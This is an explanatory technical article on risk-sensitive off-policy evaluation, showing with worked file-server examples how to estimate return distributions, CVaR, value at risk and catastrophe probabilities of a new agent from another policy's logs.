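# Risk-sensitive off-policy evaluation: estimating tail outcomes and catastrophe probabilities from logged data

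## Logged data, policies and the quantities beyond the average

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of what one decision-making system did to estimate how a different system would perform, without running the new system. The methods are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the scores that follow its actions. They are useful when a live trial would be expensive, unethical or dangerous, as with a new treatment rule in a hospital. A more recent use is evaluating language-model agents, which are AI systems that navigate websites or write and execute code. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that every live test of such an agent costs money and may have irreversible side effects.

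Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* that most methods in the field estimate only the average score. Risk-sensitive off-policy evaluation is about the bad end of the range of scores. For example, an evaluator might use a log of what an old agent did on a company's servers to estimate how badly a new agent could go wrong there.

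### Estimating the mean from another policy's log

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language-model agent is a policy, since it turns the history of an interaction into a probability distribution over the next piece of text. A *run*, also called a trajectory or episode, is one pass from start to finish, including its situations, actions and outcomes. The total score of a run is its *return*, G. The *behavior policy*, β, produced the log, and the *target policy*, π, is the policy we want to evaluate from that log. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) used both names in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, which brought the classical technique of importance sampling to this problem.

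Suppose an agent looks after a file server. When the disk fills up, it can archive old files, which earns 6 points, or delete them, which frees more space and earns 10. The old agent archives with probability 0.8 and deletes with probability 0.2, while the new agent would archive with probability 0.4 and delete with probability 0.6. Each run is a single decision, and the log records the situation, the action and the score, but not what the other action would have earned. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) study this setting in detail in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*.

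The *importance weight*, w, of a run is the number of times likelier its actions are under the target policy than under the behavior policy. An archiving run has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a deleting run has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. Now let the log contain ten runs, eight of them archivings and two of them deletions. The plain average of the returns is 6.8, which describes the old agent. Multiplying each return by its weight before averaging gives

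(8 × 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 3 × 10) / 10 = 8.4,

and that is exactly what the new agent would earn on average (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10). For a log of n runs the general formula is

estimated mean return of π = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ.

The mean return under π is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability under π times its return. Multiplying and dividing every term by the run's probability under β rewrites the same sum as the average of w × G over runs of β, which can be estimated from a log. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs is the true value.

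When a run has several steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The environment's response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the evaluator needs no model of the server or its users. The evaluator does need the behavior policy's action probabilities, but can estimate them from the data if the log does not record them, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Outsiders often cannot obtain the probability of a response from a black-box language model, a problem that *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) sets out to avoid.

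An unbiased estimator can still be badly wrong on the one log the evaluator has. If the old agent had deleted once in ten runs instead of twice, the formula would have given (9 × 0.5 × 6 + 3 × 10)/10 = 5.7, which is lower than any return the server can produce. A variant, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights (here 7.5) instead of the number of runs, and gives 7.6. It is biased, but Precup and colleagues explain that it is often steadier because an unusually large weight enters the denominator as well as the numerator.

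All of this requires *overlap*, the condition that the behavior policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take. If the old agent had never deleted anything, every logged run would be an archiving run with weight 0.4, and the estimate would be 2.4. That estimate would leave out more than half of the new agent's behavior, and the only sign of this would be that the weights average 0.4 instead of 1. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes the condition as mild for evaluating one fixed policy. It is demanding for dangerous actions, because a cautious behavior policy avoids them on purpose.

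### Four ways to describe the bad end

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's mean cost can hide disastrous episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in ten more, for a mean of only 10. They also measured the effect in simulated navigation tasks with a safety budget of 25 per episode. On one task, policies trained with a standard method called CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but a mean cost of 139 in their worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming could run the policies they were evaluating, but with 100 episodes for each trained policy, each tail average still rests on only ten episodes.

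The table below gives the probability of each return under three invented policies for a busier server. A return of −10 represents a lost afternoon of work, −28 a day-long outage, and −100 the destruction of the only copy of a customer database.

| Return | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −28 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
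| 20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Mean** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Value at risk, worst 5%** | −10 | −10 | −28 |
| **Conditional value at risk, worst 5%** | −10 | −28 | −28 |
| **Probability of losing the database** | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The three policies have the same mean return. The fullest description of each policy's returns is their *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), F(t), which gives the probability of a return of t or less. For policy B, F(−100) = 0.01, F(−10) = 0.10, F(10) = 0.91 and F(20) = 1. Several methods estimate F first because the mean and both of the risk figures that follow can be computed from it.

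*Value at risk* at level α is the smallest return t for which F(t) is at least α, so it roughly marks off the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.05 it is −10 for both policies A and B. It doesn't depend on how bad the returns past the cutoff are, so changing B's −100 to −1,000,000 would leave its value at risk at −10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) remark in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk is a bank's minimum loss in its worst cases, and they find it strange that this is what bankers ask about most.

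A second objection to value at risk matters to anyone who runs many copies of one agent. Suppose two copies work independently, and each has a 4 percent chance of a return of −100 and otherwise returns 0. At α = 0.05, each copy has a value at risk of 0 because its chance of failure is below the 5 percent cutoff. But the chance that at least one copy fails is 7.84 percent, so the value at risk of their combined return is −100. The combined risk is greater than the sum of the separate risks, and Acerbi and Tasche decline to call a quantity that allows this a risk measure.

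Their alternative, which they call expected shortfall, is better known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At level α it is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. For policy B the worst 5 percent consists of the 1 percent of runs at −100 and another 4 percent at −10:

(0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × −10) / 0.05 = −28.

It is tempting to average every return at or below the value at risk instead. That gives −19, which is wrong, because 10 percent of B's runs score −10 or less and the average then covers twice the intended share. The general formula of Acerbi and Tasche, rewritten for returns, removes the surplus. With q for the value at risk,

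CVaR at level α = (1/α) × ( E(G; G ≤ q) − q × (F(q) − α) ),

where E(G; G ≤ q) is the sum of each return up to q times its probability. For B this is (−1.9 + 10 × 0.05)/0.05, or −28 again.

As α decreases, CVaR moves toward the worst outcome. For B, it is −19 at α = 0.10 and −100 at α = 0.01. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treat value at risk as a guarantee that fails with probability α, and the difference between value at risk and CVaR as the expected extra damage when it fails. This difference is 18 points for B and zero for A and C.

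CVaR combines how often bad outcomes happen with how bad they are, so neither can be recovered from the CVaR alone. Policies B and C both have a CVaR of −28, but C causes an outage in one run out of twenty, while B loses the database in one run out of a hundred. A company that can tolerate outages but could not survive losing its data will want to know the *catastrophe probability*, the chance that a run under the target policy contains a specified disastrous event.

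The ranking of B and C depends on how the catastrophe is specified. If it is the loss of the database, B has a probability of 1 percent and C has a probability of zero. If it is any return below −20, B still has 1 percent but C has 5 percent, so the ranking reverses. The evaluator should therefore fix the definition before looking at the log. Some events don't affect the score (an agent that copies a password may still earn full marks for its task), so the log needs a separate record of whether they occurred.

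Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a principled way to decide what counts as catastrophic. Performance must fall below the baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if no agent were deployed. Because a robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than no robot, they add a lower marker, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, roughly a world without the benefits of past human effort. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has dropped from the baseline toward the orthogonal value. If the baseline were 0 and the orthogonal value −200, performance of −10 would be 5 percent of the way down and −100 would be halfway. These definitions apply to expected performance, so an evaluator who wants a probability per run must still translate them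 into a threshold or a named event.

### Signs and levels

Papers differ on whether high or low values are bad. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) work with losses, so high values are bad. Their level is the probability of staying within the cutoff, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The table's −28 for the worst 5 percent becomes 28 at level 0.95 in their convention. They write β for the level and α for the cutoff, and their other names for CVaR are mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR.

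Some papers mix the two conventions. Huang and colleagues introduce CVaR as the expected return in the lower α of outcomes, then give a formula that averages the upper 1 − α. The same formula appears in the sequel on multi-step runs by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*. With losses as input, the upper end is the bad end. With returns it is the good end, and policy B at level 0.95 would come out at a cheerful 20. (The 2021 paper also prints the importance weight upside down once, as β over π, before using it correctly.)

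From here on, low returns are bad, a loss is the negative of a return, and α is always the fraction of runs in the worst tail, so a smaller α means a more extreme tail. Figures from papers that use the opposite conventions have been converted.

### A foreign log and a rare event

Estimating a catastrophe probability from a log is difficult for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The log comes from a different policy from the one being evaluated, and the event is rare. When the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimator is an ordinary average, so only the rarity of the event makes estimation difficult.

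The example of the file server with two actions illustrates the size of each. Suppose one deletion in a hundred destroys the only copy of something important. The new agent's catastrophe probability is then 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the old agent's is 0.002. The next table gives the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) for a thousand runs, as a percentage of the true value. The row for the mean leaves out the disaster and keeps the returns at 6 and 10.

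| Quantity to estimate | 1,000 runs of the new agent | 1,000 logged runs of the old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return (8.4) | 0.7% | 4% |
| Catastrophe probability (0.006) | 41% | 71% |

The change of policy alone makes the mean more than five times harder to estimate, but the result is still usable. Rarity alone makes the estimate of the catastrophe probability very imprecise, even for an evaluator who can run the new agent freely. When the policy changes and catastrophes are rare, the old agent's log contains two catastrophes on average, and each adds 0.003 to the estimate. There is a 13.5 percent chance that the log contains none, which would make the estimate exactly zero. The chance of seeing no catastrophes in a thousand runs of the new agent is about 0.2 percent.

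Most of the estimation error here comes from the rarity of the event, because the two policies differ by only a modest factor over a single decision. But weights multiply across steps, so a run of twenty deletions would have a weight of about 3.5 billion.

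## Reweighting logged runs to estimate the whole return distribution

Importance weights correct a probability in the same way as they correct an average. The chance that a run of π returns t or less is the average, over runs of π, of a flag that equals 1 if G ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Weighting the flags in the log and averaging them therefore estimates F(t), and doing this for every t estimates the whole cumulative distribution function:

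F̂(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{Gᵢ ≤ t},

where 1{…} is the flag. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed this estimator for runs of many steps and called their method UnO. Huang and colleagues reached it independently in 2021 for single decisions, as part of a framework they named OPRA, for off-policy risk assessment. Most later work on the subject starts from these two papers.

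### A distribution from five runs

F̂ is unbiased for the same reason as the weighted mean return, with the flag in place of the return. Summing over all possible runs h gives

F(t) = Σ P_β(h) × (P_π(h) / P_β(h)) × 1{G(h) ≤ t}.

The ratio is the importance weight, so the right-hand side is the average of w × 1{G ≤ t} over runs of β. The argument requires overlap, but the server may have hidden states and a long memory, because only the action probabilities enter the weight. An evaluator can also pool logs from several behavior policies, as long as each run's weight uses the probabilities of the policy that produced it.

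Here is a log of five runs, sorted by return.

| Return | Weight | CDF of the log | F̂, the estimate for π |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One run in five returned −10, but its actions are twice as likely under π, so F̂(−10) = 2/5 = 0.4. The run that returned 2 contains an action that π never takes, and it adds nothing. The heights of the steps in F̂ serve as probabilities for every other figure. The mean is −2.1, against 0 for the log. The worst half of π's runs consists of 40 percent at −10 and 10 percent at 0, with an average of

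(0.4 × −10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = −8.

The worst half of the log itself averages only −3.6.

The short CVaR formula in the main text of Chandak and colleagues can be wrong when F̂ has large steps. For the worst 30 percent, it gives 0.4 × −10 / 0.3 = −13.3, which is lower than any return in the log. The longer formula in their appendix removes the surplus probability and gives −10. Estimates of quantities such as CVaR and the variance can also be biased even though F̂ is not, because these quantities aren't linear in F.

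### When the estimate rises above 1

The weights average 1 over many logs but rarely in any one log. If the last weight in the example were 2 instead of 1, F̂(5) would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. An evaluator can clip F̂ at 1, or self-normalize it as weighted importance sampling does for the mean, with the sum of the weights as the divisor. The remaining option is to estimate the probability of a return *above* t,

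Ŝ(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{Gᵢ > t},

and use 1 − Ŝ(t) in place of F̂(t).

| t | F̂ | Clipped | Self-normalized | 1 − Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean of the worst half** | −8 | −8 | −6.2 | −2.8 |

On the same five runs, estimates for the worst half range from −8 to −2.8. They differ because F̂(t) + Ŝ(t) always equals the average weight, here 1.2, so F̂ exceeds 1 − Ŝ by 0.2 at every t. Clipping F̂ at 1 removes this surplus from the best returns, while using 1 − Ŝ removes it from the worst. Below −10, 1 − Ŝ is −0.2, which the evaluator has to raise to zero. Self-normalizing shrinks every step of F̂ by a sixth.

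In this log the surplus came from the best run, so subtracting it from the probability of −10 is a mistake. With a real log, an analyst can't tell which weights are too large by chance and has to choose between the versions by their typical error.

### Which version suits the bad tail

For a single return t, the variances are

n × variance of F̂(t) = E(w²; G ≤ t) − F(t)²

n × variance of Ŝ(t) = E(w²; G > t) − (1 − F(t))²,

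where E(w²; G ≤ t) is the average of w² over runs of β, counting runs with a higher return as zero. The error of F̂(t) thus depends only on the weights of runs at or below t. In the bad tail there are few of those, and the variance is small. The error of 1 − Ŝ(t) depends on the weights of all the other runs.

In the file server example from the previous section, the new agent destroys an only copy with probability 0.006, and the log holds a thousand decisions of the old agent. Adding up the weights of the disasters, as F̂ does, gives a standard error of 0.0042. Adding up the weights of the harmless runs and subtracting from 1, as 1 − Ŝ does, gives a standard error of 0.032, five times the probability itself. This is because the average weight in such a log typically differs from 1 by about 0.03, and 1 − Ŝ includes that whole error. Self-normalizing does almost exactly as well as F̂ here,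 since dividing by an average weight that is 3 percent off changes the small estimated probability by only about 3 percent of its value.

So the evaluator should estimate the probability of the bad event directly, using F̂ when low returns are bad and Ŝ when the scores are costs, where high values are bad.

Huang and colleagues derived the variances for multi-step runs in their 2022 paper and noted that the part of F̂'s variance due to the choice of actions is small where F is close to 0. This implies that F̂ should have the lower variance for risk-averse measures of rewards, which emphasize the lower tail. They write instead that 1 − Ŝ has the lower variance for these measures "under reward distributions", probably because they had costs in mind. Their experiments are consistent with the formula. In Cliffwalk, a grid task in which the agent has to get past a slippery cliff, the scores are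 costs, so the bad tail is the upper one. There 1 − Ŝ far outperformed F̂ for CVaR, while F̂ did better for the average of the best outcomes. They also propose a combination that doesn't require choosing one version in advance, because it uses whichever has the smaller variance in the sample at each t. In their tests it never did worse than either version alone.

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, worked out the consequences of the wrong choice when the event is rare. They study a router, a policy that decides which language model answers a request. An operator wants evidence from old logs that at most a fraction u of requests will exceed a cost budget. Suppose the stored records contain only weighted flags for requests that stayed *within* the budget. Every failure then appears as a zero, and the operator can't tell from the records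 which action caused it. In one example, two logs produce identical flags, although one action accounts for all the failures in the first log and the other action accounts for all of them in the second.

They prove that on a simple family of problems the number of logged requests needed is proportional to

W × u / γ² with the full log, and W × (1 − u) / γ² with the within-budget flags,

where W is the largest weight and γ is the margin by which the safe policy beats the limit. At u = 0.01 the second number is 99 times the first. If the margin is a fixed share of u, tightening the limit from one request in a hundred to one in a thousand takes ten times as much data with the full log and about a hundred times as much with the flags. No cleverer processing of the flags can avoid this.

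The penalty also appeared on RouterBench, a benchmark of 36,481 prompts and five language models. A 90 percent chance of certifying a router at a 5 percent limit required about 1,900 logged requests with direct estimation of overruns and 26,700 with the within-budget estimate. A 1 percent limit required 8,600 and more than 300,000, respectively. With 3,640 requests, the direct method led to deploying a router with an average answer quality of 0.607, while the within-budget estimate nearly always led to falling back on a reference router with a quality of 0.305.

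A company that deletes its raw logs can close the gap by keeping only two totals for each candidate policy, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. Subtracting the within-budget sums from these totals gives the exact sums for the failures. A comparison method that used the known average of the weights also avoided the gap.

### A confidence band and the worst distribution inside it

With ordinary samples, a classical inequality gives a band that contains the whole true CDF with a chosen probability. Chandak and colleagues built their band in stages because they could not apply this inequality directly. The steps of a weighted CDF have unequal heights that need not add up to 1, and the runs may come from different behavior policies.

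The method starts with a single return κ. The quantity w × 1{G ≤ κ} has average F(κ), so any confidence interval for the average of a bounded quantity gives an interval for F(κ). The method uses an interval that Philip Thomas and colleagues designed in 2015 for heavy-tailed weighted data. It then repeats this at several key points, dividing the permitted error among them. If the error probabilities add up to 5 percent, all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 95 percent.

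Because a CDF never decreases, limits on F at the key points also bound it between them. A lower limit at one key point applies at every higher return, and an upper limit applies at every lower return. The evaluator must also know the smallest and largest possible returns, since F is 0 below the smallest and reaches 1 at the largest. The result is two step functions with the true CDF between them.

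Adding key points makes the steps in the band smaller but widens the interval at each point, because each interval gets a smaller share of the permitted error. Chandak and colleagues use about log n points. They use 5 percent of the logged runs to search for the positions and error shares that give the narrowest band, then compute the band from the other 95 percent.

For an invented example, let returns lie between −20 and 10, with these intervals for F:

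- between 0.02 and 0.10 at a return of −5
- between 0.20 and 0.40 at 0
- between 0.70 and 0.90 at 5

The upper staircase puts as much probability on low returns as the band allows, so it is the worst possible distribution: 10 percent at −20, 30 percent at −5, 50 percent at 0 and 10 percent at 5. The lower staircase is the best: 2 percent at −5, 18 percent at 0, 50 percent at 5 and 30 percent at 10. These two distributions give the limits for each quantity.

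| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | −3 | 5.4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | −1 |
| Probability of a return of −10 or less | 0 | 0.10 |

The tail figures are by far the least certain, and they depend heavily on the assumed minimum. If the lowest possible return were −1,000 instead of −20, the lower limit would be −1,000 for CVaR and −101 for the mean, but it would stay at 0 for the median. For other quantities, the distribution that gives the most extreme value combines parts of both staircases. The variance, for example, is largest when the distribution follows the upper staircase at low returns and then crosses to the lower one, which concentrates probability at both ends.

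All these limits hold whenever the true CDF lies inside the band, because each true quantity then lies between the smallest and largest values that the band allows. The chance that any limit in the table is wrong is therefore at most 5 percent. An evaluator can also choose a new quantity after seeing the results and get its limits from the same band.

This freedom does not extend to trying many policies and reporting the one with the best confidence limits. In a simulation by Bourigault and Bourigault, a rule that did not correct for this selection wrongly certified policies about 10 percent of the time, although its nominal error rate was 5 percent. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidate policies fixes this, and the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

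### What the bootstrap gives up

Guaranteed bands are wide, so Chandak and colleagues also offer an approximate version based on the bootstrap. The evaluator resamples the log many times with replacement, computes the quantity of interest from each resample's self-normalized CDF, and uses the spread of the results to form an interval. In their experiments these intervals were much tighter, but they have no guarantee, and the evaluator has to compute and correct them separately for each quantity. When the behavior policy's probabilities are estimated, F̂ is biased and the guaranteed band no longer applies, so only the bootstrap intervals are available.

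The missing guarantee is a serious problem for estimating catastrophe probabilities, because an artificial log can only contain events that the real log contains. In the 13.5 percent of cases in which the file server's log contains no disaster, every artificial log gives a catastrophe probability of zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. A nominal 95 percent interval therefore misses the true probability at least 13.5 percent of the time. The guaranteed bound that Bourigault and Bourigault use includes a term that depends on the largest possible weight and stays above zero even when the log contains no disaster. With weights of up to 3, the upper bound on the catastrophe probability would then be about 2.6 percent.

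### How fast the bounds shrink in experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested their method in three simulated settings:

- a model of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy tunes a formula for the insulin dose before meals
- a recommender system with a changing or constant audience
- a gridworld, in which the agent moves in eight directions and sees only part of its situation

With up to about 95,000 runs, F̂ recovered the whole CDF, along with the mean, variance, median and CVaR. The guaranteed limits for the mean were competitive with those from a method built only for the mean. The limits for the variance often needed a tenth of the data that a specialized method did. According to the appendix, the specialized method needs more data because it squares a weighted average, which also squares the weights, while each point of the CDF involves the weights only once.

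Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more runs to shrink than bounds on the median. As the invented band above shows, a tight bound on the median requires accurate limits only near the middle of the distribution, where the log has plenty of runs, while a tight bound on CVaR requires them at the low end, where a small error in probability is multiplied by a large difference in return. For evaluators interested in one figure, Chandak and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of choosing the key points to give the highest lower limit for that figure and accepting a looser band elsewhere.

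These tests were fairly easy, except for a separate experiment on drift, described below, in which the behavior policy was uniformly random. In the others, the behavior policy followed the target policy for at least half of its choices and acted at random for the rest, so the weight of a single step could never exceed 2. The experiments of Huang and colleagues also did not go far into the tail, since they measured CVaR for the worst quarter of runs. Both of their environments had runs of 200 steps, long enough for the growth of the weights to become a problem in itself, and estimators that add a learned model did better there than any of the versions above.

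### From an error in the CDF to an error in a risk figure

OPRA takes a different route from the estimated CDF to a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator knows that F̂ is within ε of the truth at every return. A risk figure is *Lipschitz* with constant L if such an error can change it by at most L × ε. Huang and colleagues worked out the constants for returns that lie in a range of width D:

| Risk figure | Constant L |
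|---|---|
| Mean | D |
| CVaR at level α | D/α |
| Variance | 3D² |
| Value at risk | none |

The means of two return distributions differ by at most the area between their CDFs. That area is at most D wide and ε high, so the means differ by at most Dε. The bound for CVaR is Dε/α because CVaR averages over only a fraction α of runs.

No constant multiple of the error in the CDF bounds the error in value at risk, because a tiny change in probability can change value at risk a lot. If an agent has a 4.9 percent chance of a return of −100 and otherwise returns 0, its value at risk at the 5 percent level is 0. At a 5.1 percent chance it is −100, although the CDF has changed by only 0.002. The evaluator can still get bounds on value at risk from a confidence band for the CDF, but there is no general rule for how fast those bounds narrow.

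OPRA estimates the CDF once, finds an ε that holds with high probability, and reports each risk figure with a margin of L × ε. As with the band, all the margins hold together. For the clipped F̂, Huang and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

ε = 4W × log(4/δ) / n + 2 × √( 2 × E(w²) × log(4/δ) / n ).

For the file server, W is 3 and E(w²) is 2, so a thousand logged decisions give ε = 0.32 at 95 percent confidence. The margin for CVaR at the 5 percent level is 0.32/0.05, more than six times the range of returns, so the bound gives no information. Getting the margin down to a tenth of the range would take about 8,000 decisions for the mean and about 2.8 million for CVaR.

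These numbers are pessimistic because they use one ε for every return. CVaR depends on the low tail, where F̂ is most accurate, but the Lipschitz margin is based on the largest error anywhere on the curve. A band whose width varies with the return avoids much of this problem. The estimator itself is not to blame, since Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no estimator of the CDF can improve on an error proportional to √(E(w²)/n) in the worst case. The Lipschitz argument is better suited to showing that a whole class of risk measures can be estimated than to giving usable margins for an extreme tail.

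The errors were smaller in practice. Huang and colleagues turned two public classification datasets into logs using a behavior policy that followed the target policy 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The error of F̂ fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, and the self-normalized version did at least as well as the plain one.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* extends the framework to logs without overlap and to weights with no upper limit. It covers policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. When the behavior policy never takes that action, the estimator counts the case as 1 at every t, as if it had ended in the worst possible return. If the old agent never touches encrypted archives, the new one always deletes them, and they make up 2 percent of cases, then F̂ is at least 0.02 at every t. The method is meant for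 choosing policies, and including these cases in the estimated risk steers it toward policies that can be evaluated from the log.

### Logs that drift and logs that keep growing

The methods so far assume that the environment is the same for every run, including future ones. Chandak and colleagues treat two departures from this assumption. If conditions change abruptly, as when a treatment is given to a different group of patients, they assume that no point of the CDF shifts by more than ε and widen the band by ε on each side. The value of ε has to come from outside the old log. The band also widens by the same amount for large and small probabilities, so with ε = 0.02 it can't show that a catastrophe has a probability below 2 percent.

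Regression can handle gradual drift because F̂ is unbiased even for a single run. Each run gives a very noisy estimate of F(κ) at its own point in time, and the regression fits a trend to these estimates and extends it to the next run. A form of bootstrap that tolerates uneven noise gives approximate confidence limits. One test used 1,000 episodes from a recommender system to predict episode 1,001. The ordinary band was tighter and performed well when users' interests were constant, but it did not contain the true CDF when interests drifted. The trend-based band was wider but more accurate under drift. The method relies on the trend continuing in a form that the regression can represent.

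The 2021 bands' guarantee covers only one analysis of a log whose size was fixed in advance. An evaluator who recomputes the band every night as the log grows, and stops on the first good result, has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed limits for single decisions that hold at all times simultaneously and don't require a known maximum weight. Their tightest version has an imaginary gambler bet against each candidate value and discards the value once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold (for 95 percent confidence). They also give a version for logs of fixed size, which in their simulations was considerably tighter than the 2015 interval that UnO uses at its key points. Replacing that interval is therefore an obvious way to improve UnO's band for single decisions.

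In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) also removed the fixed key points. Each new return splits the gap between two earlier ones, and the width of the band at t depends on how many times the gap around t has been split. If the returns arrive in random order, that number grows only logarithmically with n, and the basic band for unweighted data narrows at a rate of √(log n / n). A version for weighted logs again needs no maximum weight and allows each run to depend on earlier ones in any way.

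A steady trend in the returns can cause many more splits and a much wider band. The band also describes the average distribution over the runs so far. If a server is becoming harder to manage, the next run may be riskier than that average, and predicting its risk still requires an assumption about the trend.

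## Adding a learned model of consequences

Reweighting gives each logged run a single weight. If a run has twenty actions and the target policy would never take one of them, the run gets weight zero and its other nineteen steps contribute nothing to the estimate. Huang and colleagues (2022) reduce this waste with a learned model of consequences, which estimates what each action leads to in each situation. An evaluator can chain these estimates to work out the results of action sequences that no logged run contains.

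### Building the distribution backward

The chaining rests on a simple fact. A run that has just earned r ends with a total of t or less exactly when its remaining steps earn t − r or less. Write F(t | s) for the probability that π, starting from situation s, earns t or less. Then

F(t | s) = average of F(t − r | s′),

where the average is over the action that π takes in s, the score r that follows and the next situation s′. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so F is 0 for negative t and 1 otherwise. This is the *distributional Bellman equation*, written for CDFs. If later scores count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, then (t − r)/γ replaces t − r. With logged data, the evaluator averages over β's actions instead and multiplies each term by the weight of that single action.

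Suppose a run on the file server has two decisions, each scored 6 for archiving, 10 for a safe deletion and −100 for a deletion that destroys an only copy. The new agent's chance of a disaster at the second decision is 0.006. At the first decision, the chance of a total of −50 or less is

0.4 × F(−56) + 0.594 × F(−60) + 0.006 × F(50) = 0.4 × 0.006 + 0.594 × 0.006 + 0.006 × 1 = 0.012,

with F taken at the second decision. The three terms stand for an archiving, a safe deletion and a disaster, after which no second score can bring the total back above −50.

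The *direct method* runs this recursion on a model fitted to the log. The simplest model is a table of how often each score and next situation followed each action. The evaluator works from the last step to the first, using π's action probabilities, and averages the result over the logged starting situations.

The method's advantage is clear in longer runs. Over twenty decisions, the new agent has an 11.3 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. A thousand runs of the old agent contain about 4,000 deletions and 40 disasters, and a model that pools the deletions estimates that chance with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Reweighting whole runs has a standard error of about 1,300 percentage points, even though a probability can't exceed 100 percent, because a few possible logs have enormous weights.

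Using a learned model means assuming that a twentieth deletion is exactly as risky as a first, which reweighting doesn't require. More generally, the recorded situation must contain everything that affects what happens next (the *Markov property*). *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists this property among the conditions for recovering a return distribution from another policy's log, along with overlap and sequential exchangeability (roughly, no unrecorded factor influences both the actions and their outcomes).

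Failures of this assumption can be hard to detect. Suppose the first eight deletions in a run only remove spare copies, and the danger starts with the ninth. The old agent makes nine or more deletions in about 1 percent of its runs, and the new agent does so in 94 percent. A model that doesn't count earlier deletions will learn that deleting is nearly harmless, and a longer log will only make its wrong estimate more precise. Huang and colleagues warn that the bias of the direct method can be large and hard to characterize, especially when the log covers too little or the situations have many dimensions.

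### Correcting the model with logged outcomes

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it. With F̄ for the model's CDF, the estimate for a logged run at situation s is

F̂(t | s) = F̄(t | s) + w × ( F̂((t − r)/γ | s′) − F̄(t | s, a) ).

The term F̄(t | s) is the model's prediction for π before anyone looks at what the logged run did next. Inside the bracket, F̄(t | s, a) is its prediction for the action a that the run actually took. The other term in the bracket is the estimate one step later, which ends in the run's real outcome. The bracket therefore measures how wrong the model was about this action, and w, the weight of this one action, adjusts for how often π would take it. Averaging over all runs gives F̂(t). (The version without recursion that Huang and colleagues print in their main text is off by one step in the model terms, so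 the recursive version is the one to implement.)

For the server with a single decision, let the event be a disaster and let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a deletion causes one. Each logged decision then contributes as follows.

| Logged decision | Share of the log | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving | 0.800 | 0.6q |
| Safe deletion | 0.198 | 0.6q − 3q |
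| Disastrous deletion | 0.002 | 0.6q + 3 × (1 − q) |

The average is 0.006, the true value, for every q, so the estimator is unbiased even with a bad model, provided the weights are right. If the weights are wrong but the model is right, the corrections average to zero and the estimator is still unbiased. It is called doubly robust because of these two protections.

A bad model still makes the estimate noisier. For a thousand logged decisions, the standard errors are:

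| Model's risk per deletion (truth: 0.01) | Standard error (truth: 0.006) |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as plain reweighting | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 0.0054 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 |

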